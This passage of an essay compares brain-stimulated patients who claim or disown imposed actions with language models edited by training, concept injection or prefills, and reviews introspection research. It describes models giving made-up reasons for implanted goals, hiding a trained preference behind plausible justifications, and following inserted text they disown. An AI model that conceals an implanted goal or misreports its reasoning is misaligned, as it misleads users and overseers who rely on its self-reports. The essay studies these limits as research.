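An inference made only after the movement would not explain this, because no movement had happened yet. The man had probably begun trying to move by then, since the computer detected an attempt 1.2 seconds after the go signal, on average. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that the rhythm may affect how motor areas later exchange signals with the areas that process sight and touch, and they accept that reasoning after the movement may also contribute.

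The team found a similar relation in 30 healthy volunteers who imagined squeezing a hand to close a virtual one. On the relevant trials, the computer closed the hand regardless of their brain activity, so the rhythm predicted how much control they felt even though they had none. All of this evidence is correlational. To show that the rhythm affects the sense of agency, researchers would have to change the rhythm and see whether people's answers changed too.

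### How the accounts handle the patients

The table compares the two accounts with cases from earlier sections. "Patch" means the account needs an extra assumption to fit what the patient said.

| Case | What the patient said | Comparator account | Inference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex: hand moves | "You did that" | Predicts disowning; patch for "you" | Predicts disowning and "you" |
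| Supplementary motor area: limb stays still | "Urge to move right arm" | Patch: no movement to compare | Predicts no claim to have moved; leaves the urge unexplained |
| Parietal cortex: limb stays still | "I had a desire to roll my tongue" | Patch: no movement to compare | Predicts no claim to have moved; leaves the wish unexplained |
| Internal capsule: head turns | Was looking for slippers | Patch: the current must also have produced a prediction | Patch: the thought probably came after the movement |
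| Left frontal lobe: laughter (AK) | The surgeons were funny | Patch: does not cover reasons | Predicts that she names a visible cause |
| Split brain: hand picks a shovel | It was for the chicken shed | Patch: the speaking half sent no command | Predicts a plausible reason; patch for timing |

The comparator account explains sudden movements best and reasons worst, though it was never meant to explain reasons. It also has trouble explaining how P.S. experienced his left hand pointing to the shovel. The speaking half of his brain gave that hand no command, so it should have had no prediction of the movement, and the pointing should have seemed foreign. A defender could suppose that some signal about the coming movement passed between the two halves through deeper parts of the brain, but nobody has shown that this happened in his case.

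The inference account covers more of the cases in the table, but it often works only without its first cue, priority, which is that the thought comes before the action. Delgado's patient and P.S. seem to have thought of their reasons after they moved. Wegner and Wheatley acknowledge that split-brain patients can be an exception to priority, and suggest that the other cues may then be enough. But if any two of the three cues are enough, the account rules out much less. It would also have to explain why Penfield's patients, whose hands moved without a prior thought, did not invent one.

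Knowing about the surgeon helps to explain the difference, since it gave Penfield's patients another possible cause, while P.S. knew of none when his hand went to the shovel. This doesn't explain Delgado's case, because his patient had electrodes too. Perhaps the smooth turn of the head felt so nearly normal that the patient never thought of the electrodes, whereas a twitch made Penfield's patients look for a cause. If so, a patient who did not know about the stimulation would still say "I didn't do that" when her hand twitched, but would not say "you did".

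That experiment would not separate the two accounts, because both predict that she will say the twitch was not hers. Playing words to her before the movement might separate them. If she heard "fist" two seconds before a current closed her hand, the inference account predicts that she would claim the movement as her own more often than if she heard "lamp". The comparator account predicts that the word would make no difference, unless hearing it led her to prepare the movement. Recordings from the hand muscles could help check for that.

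### Before or after the plan

In these cases, people seem to regard the effect of stimulation as their own if it enters before the brain forms a plan and to disown it if it enters afterward, though this summary may be too simple. A current in the motor cortex acts near the end of the process, without any earlier plan to move, and patients disown the resulting movement. A current in the parietal cortex seems to act earlier, and one man said he had a desire. Mr. B.'s stimulation changed what he enjoyed long before he planned to buy any particular record, and he regarded the taste as his own.

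In some other cases, nobody knows whether the rule holds. Bonicalzi and Haggard write that stimulating the supplementary motor area can produce movements that patients identify as their own, which would fit the rule. But it is unclear whether the Yale patients regarded the urges they felt as their own. Fibres in the internal capsule run both to and from the cortex, so nobody can say what stage the current reached when it turned the patient's head. It would be circular to conclude that it acted early because the patient felt the movement was their own.

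The motor cortex may do more than relay a finished plan. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, worked with a paralysed man using the same kind of interface. They sometimes switched off the stimulation of his forearm, so that he intended to move but his hand stayed still. Firing in his motor cortex rose on average about 14 milliseconds after the time at which he said he had first intended to move. The method was only precise to about 120 milliseconds, so it does not show which came first, but the result suggests that the motor cortex is already active around the time a person feels the intention.

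Several cases contradict the rule. In the Sydney patients, the current made the hand ready to grasp before there was anything to grasp. The current seems to have acted before any plan to take the pen, yet the men said that the hand wanted to move. The woman in Amsterdam whose sexual desire suddenly increased disowned that desire, even though it came well before any particular act.

There are also things that enter late and that people own. The current on the paralysed man's forearm arrived after his brain had issued the command, and he claimed nearly every movement that matched it. In the choice-blindness experiment, the wrong photograph arrived after the volunteer had chosen, and she defended it. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain learned of the shovel only once the hand had picked it. (If Pinto is right that a split-brain patient is still one person, P.S. did have a plan, and his case no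 longer counts against the rule.)

The French premotor patients fit neither half of the rule, because they did not notice their movements.

Conflict explains these exceptions better than timing does. The Sydney men were trying not to grab, and the woman in Amsterdam did not want to be so preoccupied with sex. The paralysed man's matching movements were the ones he had attempted, and the volunteers holding the wrong photograph did not notice anything wrong. Perhaps people disown something when they notice that it conflicts with what they predicted or want. Timing would then matter indirectly, because a current that acts early can change the prediction or the desire itself, so that the result conflicts with it less.

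This version also has an exception. The woman in Cleveland laughed her usual laugh and felt amused. Nothing she reported suggests that she was trying not to laugh, but she still said that something was making her do it.

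## The argument from human patients to edited AI systems

People seem to disown an action or a want mostly when it conflicts with something they expected or wanted. If a language model worked the same way, changing its goals early enough might leave nothing for the new goal to conflict with. The model would then treat the goal as its own and give reasons for it, as Delgado's patient did for head turns caused by stimulation. This argument extrapolates from a small number of patients to a very different kind of system, and whether it holds depends partly on what it means for a model to own a goal.

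### Three ways to own a goal

Suppose a travel company trains a model to favour trains. The model then recommends the train from Paris to Milan to a user who would have saved time and money by flying. It could treat the preference as its own in three senses:

- It names the goal. When the user asks whether it prefers any way of travelling, it answers that it prefers trains.
- It explains its actions by the goal. When the user asks why it recommended the train to Milan, it answers that it prefers trains.
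- It stands by the goal. When the user points out that the company put the preference there, it goes on favouring trains.

Naming a goal is weak evidence of ownership, since the woman in Amsterdam could name her sudden sexual desire but still disowned it. Naming may also be easier to get right than explaining. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) cite the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who held that people can often report what they were attending to during a task but need further inference to explain why they reached a decision. Similarly, a model might correctly report a preference for trains but be wrong about whether that preference led to a particular recommendation.

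Explanations can also go wrong as P.S.'s did when he said that standing up was his own act but attributed it to a need to stretch. The travel model would make a similar mistake if it justified recommending the train by saying that Milan's main station is closer to the centre than the airport. That is true, but the model would be presenting the recommendation as its own without acknowledging the preference behind it. This is worse for the user than an open "I prefer trains", because nothing in the answer hints at the edit.

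One way to expose such an answer is to refute the reason it gives. Šekrst and Geld cite work by Jonathan Haidt in which people whose reasons for a moral judgement were refuted one after another kept the judgement and looked for new reasons. If the user says the hotel is next to the airport and the model then gives a different argument for the train, the station was probably not the reason.

A model's output can also endorse a goal when its answer has no consequences. A more informative test would be to offer the model the option of dropping the goal for the rest of the conversation, and then check what it recommends.

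### Comparisons already in print

Several authors have compared language models with patients, mostly to discuss the models' explanations. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, likens chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, to Gazzaniga's interpreter. Some philosophers think that conscious experience consists partly of an inner story that does not match the brain's real workings. If they are right, she argues, training models to report their reasoning accurately would remove a feature that these philosophers would look for in a conscious system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, also make the comparison with the interpreter but call it speculative. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens models' explanations to the confabulations of brain-damaged patients.

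In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention choice blindness and invented reasons in people. They suspect that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, has a similar gap between what it does and what it reports, though they say the evidence is still thin. They also wonder whether a suitably divided model could hold two sets of reportable contents that sometimes disagree, like the halves of a split brain.

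The closest comparison with electrical stimulation comes from a blog post, Laserson's *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, which compares concept injection with an experiment that William Newsome's group published in 1990. Monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and current in a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex biased their choices. Newsome wished he could know what this was like for the monkey. Laserson points out that Claude, unlike the monkey, can answer questions. Human patients can too. Also, the current in Newsome's experiment altered a judgement about dots rather than a goal.

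Another post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, compares concept injection to a drug. A person can recognise a drug's effects and resist them, or welcome them, as people who take medication for attention problems do. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes comparing damaged models with damaged brains, but it is about language errors.

None of these works argues from stimulated patients to the claim that a model will own an implanted goal. That step is an inference, and it goes roughly like this:

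1. In people, self-attribution depends on where a cause enters and which cues are available, not on the true origin of the action or want.
2. A language model's reports about itself also come from a process with limited access to causes.
3. Many edits act before the model forms its answer.
4. So an edited model will often own the imposed goal and supply reasons for it.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that people claim imposed acts as their own because of their limited access, and not because of something else about people that models don't share.

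### Few patients, and ill ones

The human evidence is scarce, and most of it comes from people who were ill. The stockings and choice-blindness experiments partly address these problems because they tested healthy people. But choosing between two photographs is very different from having a goal, so these experiments support the claim about self-attribution more strongly for single acts and choices than for lasting wants.

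They also suggest that the claim is too strong. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study in which Rebouillat and colleagues combined choice blindness with a brain-computer interface. People's reports depended on both internal evidence about their decision and the feedback they received, and false feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. So the true origin of a choice does affect what people say about it if it leaves traces they can detect. A safer premise is that the origin matters only through such traces. The argument can still work with this premise, but only for edits that leave few detectable traces.

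### What a model can report about itself

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be far from what it did. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding numbers of about that size. When someone asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

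In another test, researchers included a suggested answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that such tests exaggerate the problem.

These gaps may have a structural cause. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contain a small set of internal patterns that stand for things the model is ready to say. Far more processing happens outside this set. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model answered that a Spanish passage was in French, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish.

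This is a little like a split-brain patient who can respond correctly with his hand to something he cannot report in speech. One difference is that the set of things the model can report is not fixed, whereas P.S. could not have reported the snow scene by trying harder. Dehaene and Naccache note that a count of the characters in a line is normally not reportable but becomes so when a task requires it. A model's access to the causes of its behavior may therefore depend a good deal on what someone asks it.

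A more serious objection is that a model's descriptions of itself may not depend on its own workings at all. The model has learned from human text how people talk about themselves, and its developers have trained it further on how to talk about its own character. Šekrst and Geld argue that this further training gives a model its vocabulary for self-description. The pseudonymous researcher vgel worked with a small model whose training had taught it to deny that it could introspect. Such a model might deny having an implanted goal whether or not it had one, while a model trained to sound warm and opinionated might claim almost any goal a user mentioned.

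The analogy can hold even if a model's self-descriptions are learned, because people also rely on general theories to explain themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. But a developer could train a model to claim more or fewer goals without changing what it can detect about itself, whereas no company decides how a patient explains her actions. The "often" in the conclusion therefore can't refer to a fixed rate. The informative measure is how much the edit changes the model's answers.

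A model can also reread its own words, so one that has written three paragraphs in praise of trains can infer that it favours them, as any other reader could. Lindsey therefore does not count a report as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output. On the inference account, though, patients also draw on what they can observe of their own behaviour. P.S., for example, could see his left hand on the shovel.

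The models had a better record of their choices than the human volunteers did. In the choice-blindness experiment, volunteers could check only their memory of a face. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version with fifteen models, in which the experimenters misstated which of two responses a model had preferred. The model's first answer was still in the conversation, so it could have caught the error by looking back.

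The record can also mislead, because it labels who wrote each passage and labels a prefill as the model's own words. These labels can affect a model's answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer that was shown as its own. This tendency almost disappeared when the experimenters attributed the answer to another model. Whoever writes a prefill therefore also supplies one of the main cues about who wrote it.

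### Which edits come before the answer

A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, with another pass through its layers for each. An edit can therefore be early or late in two ways, because it can enter in the first or last layers, and before or after the model starts its answer. Gurnee and colleagues call the last few layers a "motor" regime because the patterns there switch from representing what the model is processing to representing the word it is about to produce.

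| Edit | When it acts | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Training that installs a goal | At every word, possibly in many layers | Mr. B.'s taste for Johnny Cash |
| Concept injection in the middle layers, before the answer | Before the model has settled on its words | The man who had a desire to roll his tongue |
| Concept injection in the last layers | As each word is about to come out | A hand movement evoked from the motor cortex |
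| A prefill, or a word that someone swaps | After the point at which the model would have chosen the word | The swapped photograph |

The last column is an inference from timing and does not imply that the mechanisms are alike.

One problem is that an edit may act at every step, including while the model answers questions about it. Lindsey gives the example of stimulating whatever leads a model to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because the injection makes that word more likely. The model would appear to claim the thought as its own, but it may not have recognised anything. Likewise, an injection that pushes a model towards the word "train" could lead it to claim that it likes trains.

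Researchers can switch off an injected goal before asking the system to judge it, so that the injection doesn't affect the answer. A goal that came from training is harder to switch off, so the system judging it is always one that the training has changed. Mr. B. posed the same difficulty, except that his stimulation sometimes stopped when the batteries ran out.

It is also unclear whether an injection in the middle layers changes what the model computes from afterwards, as the argument requires, or merely pushes the model towards a certain output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared these possibilities in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* In a model they had trained to keep track of a changing value, they could alter the stored value, and the model applied the next operation to the altered one.

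In the two other models they examined, however, the usual method of injection did very little when the injections were only as large as the changes that occur naturally in a model's activity. The injections that worked were 77 times the size of a typical natural change in one model and 26 times in the other. An injection that strong may be more like the current that closed a man's fist than like a new wish, even if it enters well before the last layers. So we can't tell from the layer where an edit enters whether it changed a goal or forced an output, just as a current applied to one part of the brain may have its effect somewhere else.

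### No body and no memory of before

Penfield's patients received signals from their joints and skin when a hand moved without their command. A language model has no body, and nobody has found a copy of a motor command in such a model. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no lasting memory of events, because a conversation does not change its long-term connections. They think its representation of itself is probably very different from a person's.

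These differences make models less likely to disown late changes, but not less likely to treat imposed goals as their own. On the comparator account, a system that never checked results against predictions would have less reason to disown anything. The lack of memory has a similar effect, because the travel model, unlike many of de Haan's patients, has no earlier self to compare with. It cannot notice that its preference for trains is new unless somebody shows it its old conversations.

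This preserves the conclusion but weakens the analogy. If models treat imposed goals as their own because they have no body or past, then the conclusion is true for reasons that have little to do with patients.

Models may make a similar comparison, however. A model predicts each word before it appears in the conversation, and Lindsey suggests that some models check the words on their side of the conversation against these stored predictions. A word inserted by someone else would then produce a mismatch, somewhat as an evoked twitch does in a person. But this check would not expose a trained goal. A model trained to favour rail travel predicts that it will recommend the train, so its recommendation matches the prediction.

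### Predictions that could fail

The human cases suggest five predictions about edited models, each of which an experiment could contradict.

| Prediction | Human case behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models disown late changes, such as prefills and swapped words | The hand movement: "You did that" | Models claim these words about as often as words they chose |
| Models own earlier changes and explain them | The patient who looked for slippers | Models suspect an outside cause, or say they don't know, as often as with late changes |
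| Telling models about possible tampering makes them disown more | The urge to urinate on a sham trial | The warning makes no difference |
| Models can notice a change without knowing its source or content | "Something was making me laugh" | Models that notice a change nearly always identify it correctly |
| Models own lasting changes more than brief ones | Mr. B. and his records | Models disown trained goals as often as injected ones of similar strength |

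Even the human evidence for the prediction about late changes is mixed. Patients disowned the twitch of a hand, but most volunteers who received the wrong photograph defended it. A swapped word might be as jarring as the twitch or as easy to miss as the photograph. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found that models almost never recognised swapped words as tampering, which already counts against the prediction. If models disown only the insertions that clash with the rest of the text, then disowning depends on the clash rather than on how late the change is made.

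If models weigh cues by reliability, as people may do, a warning should matter most when they have little other evidence. It should therefore have a larger effect on whether models disown a trained preference than on whether they disown an absurd word in a prefill. Researchers would need to give the same warning to unedited models. If those models disowned their ordinary answers just as often, the warning would have worked by suggestion alone.

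Suppose a test of whether models notice changes to their internal activity uses only normal and altered trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "someone tampered with me" and "my state is unusual" are then true on exactly the same trials. A model could pass by detecting only that something was odd. A fair test also needs trials in which a strange prompt makes the model's state unusual but nobody has edited its internal activity directly. The Cleveland patient said that "something" was making her laugh, which suggests that people can also detect the oddness without identifying its cause.

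Brief and lasting changes are hard to compare because the usual ways of making them differ in other ways too. Training can alter how a model describes itself as well as what it favours, while an injection may be many times stronger than anything that occurs naturally. Researchers would first have to match their effects on behaviour, for example by adjusting both until the model recommended the train equally often, and then ask whose preference it was.

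Even if all five predictions came true, a model might be imitating the human pattern, because its training text is full of people explaining themselves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes the imitation explanation harder to separate from the original argument, since it uses split-brain patients as evidence that people also decide by completing patterns. With models, unlike patients, researchers can use an unedited copy as a control. They can show the copy the edited model's conversation, as if the copy had written it, and ask why it recommended the train. If the copy also mentions the station in Milan, the edited model could have found that reason just by reading the conversation.

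## What language models say when they have been altered

Penfield made a patient's hand move and then asked the patient about it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran a similar experiment on nine versions of the company's model Claude. He inserted a word into the model's response and then asked the model about it.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey gave the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked it to name the word that came to mind. He prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident.

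Lindsey then repeated the test, but while the model was processing the sentence, he injected the concept of the word he was about to prefill. The models now said more often that they had meant the word. In the two examples he prints, Claude Opus 4.1 also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. One was plausible enough for the model to state confidently, but the other, for "bread", was so strange that the model took it back.

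Lindsey defines the apology rate as the share of trials in which a model described the word as accidental or unintended. He plots the rates for 50 sentence-word pairs without listing the numbers, but the conditions clearly differ.

| What he injected | When | Apologies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Usual |
| The concept of the prefilled word | Before the word | Clearly less frequent |
| The concept of another, random word | Before the word | No similar drop |
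| The concept of the prefilled word | After the word, during the question | No similar drop |

Injecting a random concept did not work, so the model was not just becoming more agreeable after any disturbance. Injecting the concept of bread during the question did not work either, so an active concept of bread was not enough to make the model defend "bread". Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not just made it misread the text. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on what was active inside it before the word appeared. Both the inference account and the comparator account predict this, with the earlier activity serving as the prior thought in the first and as the prediction in the second.

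The effect is probably smaller than the examples suggest. Lindsey compared the models at whichever layer and strength worked best for each, and he counted the withdrawn explanation of "bread" as an acceptance. The wording of his question is a bigger problem for the comparison with patients, because it gave the model no way to blame anybody else. Someone who says the wrong word by accident has still said it. A model that answers "accident" therefore denies intending the word but not necessarily saying it, which is a weaker denial than a patient's "You did that."

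### "Me" or "not me"

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models a chance to say that text attributed to them was not theirs. They used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, on which a model had given the same answer to seven rewordings of the question. They then inserted a passage favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked whether anyone had inserted any of its text, and it had to reply "me" or "not me".

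Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, disowned between 9% and 35% of these passages, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written itself. It could therefore distinguish its own text from somebody else's to some extent, but it claimed most of the passages somebody else had written.

The model's next actions often did not match what it said. Sometimes it denied that the passage was its own but still went along with it. It also sometimes returned to its usual preference while claiming the passage as its own.

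| Where the researchers wrote the passage | Disowned it but followed it | Claimed it but did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

A model that disowns a passage but follows it resembles the man whose fist Delgado closed. The models in the last column are more like stroke patients who deny that an arm is paralysed but still allow for the paralysis when they act. A test that records only the model's verdict would miss these cases. However, the model may have gone back to its usual preference without detecting that the passage was foreign.

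Conflict seems to affect disowning less in models than in people. In tests by Wang and colleagues, conflict between a passage and the model's preference strongly affected whether the model followed the passage, but had less effect on whether the model disowned it. Disowning depended more on whether the passage sounded like the model's own writing.

Some models were also more likely to claim a successful attempt at a programming task as their own than a failed one, much as patients may blame a stimulator for acts they regret. When the passages described serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no examples of similar misconduct by the model itself for comparison. Disowning a passage may partly have been a way of condemning the misconduct.

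Language models rarely mention an alteration unless asked. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue a conversation containing a replaced passage, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on it, and they did so rarely.

### What the model compares its words with

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) investigated what Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, compares its words with when judging whether it wrote them. They gave it a loose request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and told it to report afterwards whether someone else had begun its answer. When they began the answer with "Haggis is", the model tended to report that someone had. They then replaced its stored record of the request with the record of a request to describe haggis. The probability that it would report someone else's opening fell below 1% for four of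 the five topics they tested this way, and to 16% for the other.

G. and Lindsey also produced the reverse effect. In all eight subjects they tried, they found a point where swapping the record made the model disown an answer it had produced on its own.

They could change the model's verdict even by making the swap after it had finished answering. The model therefore seems to work out who wrote the text only when it has to report on it. Llama is also less certain about the next word when it reads another model's answer than when it reads its own, but the part of its activity that tracks surprise played no role in the verdict. This loosely resembles the distinction in people between an immediate feeling of agency and a later judgement about it, although these results don't show that the model feels anything.

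G. and Lindsey describe the stored record as holding the model's intention. But it also holds the request, and an answer about haggis fits a request about haggis no matter who wrote it, so the model may have checked the answer against the question rather than against its intention. Lindsey's test with Claude separates these possibilities better, because in that test the model could still reproduce the sentence it had read.

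### Noticing an injected concept

Unlike a prefill, an injected concept need not leave visible words behind. Lindsey told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model's response reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

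The model sometimes failed to report an injected concept even though the concept affected its answer. After Lindsey injected "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he injected "vegetables" very strongly, it stopped answering the question and said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. A strong enough injection apparently disrupts the model's judgement as well as the state it is supposed to judge. There is a similar worry about patients whose stimulation makes them manic.

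The model seemed to notice injected concepts much less often without the explanation beforehand. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found an even larger effect of context in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed the injection before asking about it, so it could not directly affect the model's answer. The probability that the model would say yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then gave the model the summary of Lindsey's paper and an explanation of how a language model could have access to its earlier internal states. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

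The probability did not rise as much on trials without an injection, which suggests that the text telling the model it can introspect did more than encourage it to claim that it had. The result still doesn't generalise well. The same text cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler helped it more than the text on introspection did.

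The model's internal activity held more information than its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a method that shows what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in some late layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny such things, but they did not test this.

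Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found some support for that explanation in another model, Gemma 3 27B. When they suppressed the activity behind its trained refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of injections, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. But training also appears to help produce the ability. Before the later stages of training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers have published its intermediate versions, the difference between real and absent injections appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

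Direct training can make models much better at noticing injected concepts. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections after training, up from 7.9%, with no false alarms, and named the concept on 71.2% of trials. The skill carried over only to injections that resembled those in training, so the models had probably learned to recognise one kind of disturbance.

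Noticing the injected patterns did not help the trained models resist them. Rivera and Africa injected patterns that pushed models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five trained models they tested gave the intended wrong answer more often than untrained copies did. Gemma 2 9B gave it 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after. Part of the reason is that strong injections often made the untrained copies produce nonsense, while the trained models still gave fluent wrong answers. In failing to resist, the trained models were more like the man with the fist than the three Sydney patients, who could hold back.

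### Apples

Models that detect an injected concept often misidentify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but it correctly named no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%.

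The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant things, regardless of what Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had some access to the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should resemble the right answer, such as "sea" for "ocean". When told to "name a word", Qwen outputs "apple" with 97% probability, so it seems to detect that something is odd and then fill in the most readily available word. AK did something similar when she named whatever was in front of her as the cause of her laughter, though she had a real feeling of amusement to explain.

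In another version, Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the model's side of the conversation beforehand. This helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detects and names injections through largely separate internal mechanisms. Naming the concept correctly is therefore weak evidence that the model detected the injection.

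### A bias towards "yes"

The most damaging criticism, at least for small models, is that injections may just make them say yes. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injected thought, and also asked unrelated questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection pushed the model towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question (correlation 0.999), leaving no additional effect that could count as detection.

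The bias toward answering yes is weaker in larger models but still present. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and injections did not make it say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald tried stranger questions that looked more like the real test. With one setting of the injection, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it reported injections into itself more often than it answered yes to either question, so some of the detection was probably real. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

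Macar and colleagues give another reason to doubt that bias explains everything. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, injecting a pattern and injecting its opposite both led to detection in 23.3% of cases. This could not happen if detection came from a single "yes" direction in the model's activity.

Hahami and colleagues also designed a test in which a bias towards "yes" cannot raise the score. They injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. At their best settings, Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights scored about 65% and 88%, while one with 1 billion did no better than guessing. Averages over all settings were far lower. In a harder version with ten sentences, the largest model averaged 16.8%, against 10% for guessing. Training on this task raised the smallest model's average from 9.6%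 to 60.6%. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can tell which sentence is different, not that it knows someone altered its activity.

### Altered input or altered activity

Singh and colleagues tested that distinction in their "reality check" by adding trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result when they only had to distinguish injections from normal trials. When the new trials were included, both models labelled many of them as injections.

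The label was understandable when only those two answers were available, because a trial in which the prompt orders a model to be obsessed with something isn't really normal. Singh and colleagues therefore added "textual manipulation" as a third answer. Llama still performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general, but acknowledge that training could probably teach models to distinguish injection from textual manipulation.

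Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that Qwen can report an intervention, not that it has the stronger kind of introspection, in which a model represents facts about its own states. They concede that they have not tested whether Qwen can distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt, and one of their own results suggests that it might not be able to. In some trials they told Qwen, falsely, that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. Qwen detected the injection about as well as when they described the method correctly, so it apparently could not identify the kind of change they had made.

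This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection, but it weakens the comparison with patients much less, since the Cleveland patient could not identify what was making her laugh either.

### Preferences that training put there

Injecting a concept disturbs a model only temporarily, but training can give it a lasting preference, which it can sometimes describe correctly. According to Lindsey, *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked how they chose between lotteries. G. and Lindsey add that nobody had described these tendencies to the models.

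Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, which Lindsey also describes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each feature of an option. When choosing a flat, for example, a model might give price a lot of weight and the view very little. Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually care about. The models then reported their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

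As Singh and colleagues point out, Plunkett's team accepts that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them. Similarly, a person can know that she is a cautious driver without noticing what made her brake a moment ago.

Newer results are less encouraging. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that was trained to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. Training raised its compliance from 4% to 90%. When asked to list its five restrictions, it named an average of 0.16 of them, compared with 0.48 before training, when it had no restrictions and could only have been guessing. Perhaps training the model not to write an ingredient's name also made it less likely to write that name when asked what it avoided. Its answers were still more accurate than an attempt to read the restrictions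 from its internal activity, so it had not lost all access to what it had learned.

A preference for risk is easier to report than a list of forbidden ingredients, perhaps because it is a broad trait that people often talk about, while the list is specific and arbitrary. But that would not explain the result with Plunkett's random weights. The models and training also differed.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) raises another doubt, that models' statements about themselves are mostly generic. After researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, the predictions improved on one test. But the training also made the models behave more like other models, so a description of a typical model would have become more accurate for them too. Any test of whether a model knows its own preferences needs to subtract this kind of improvement.

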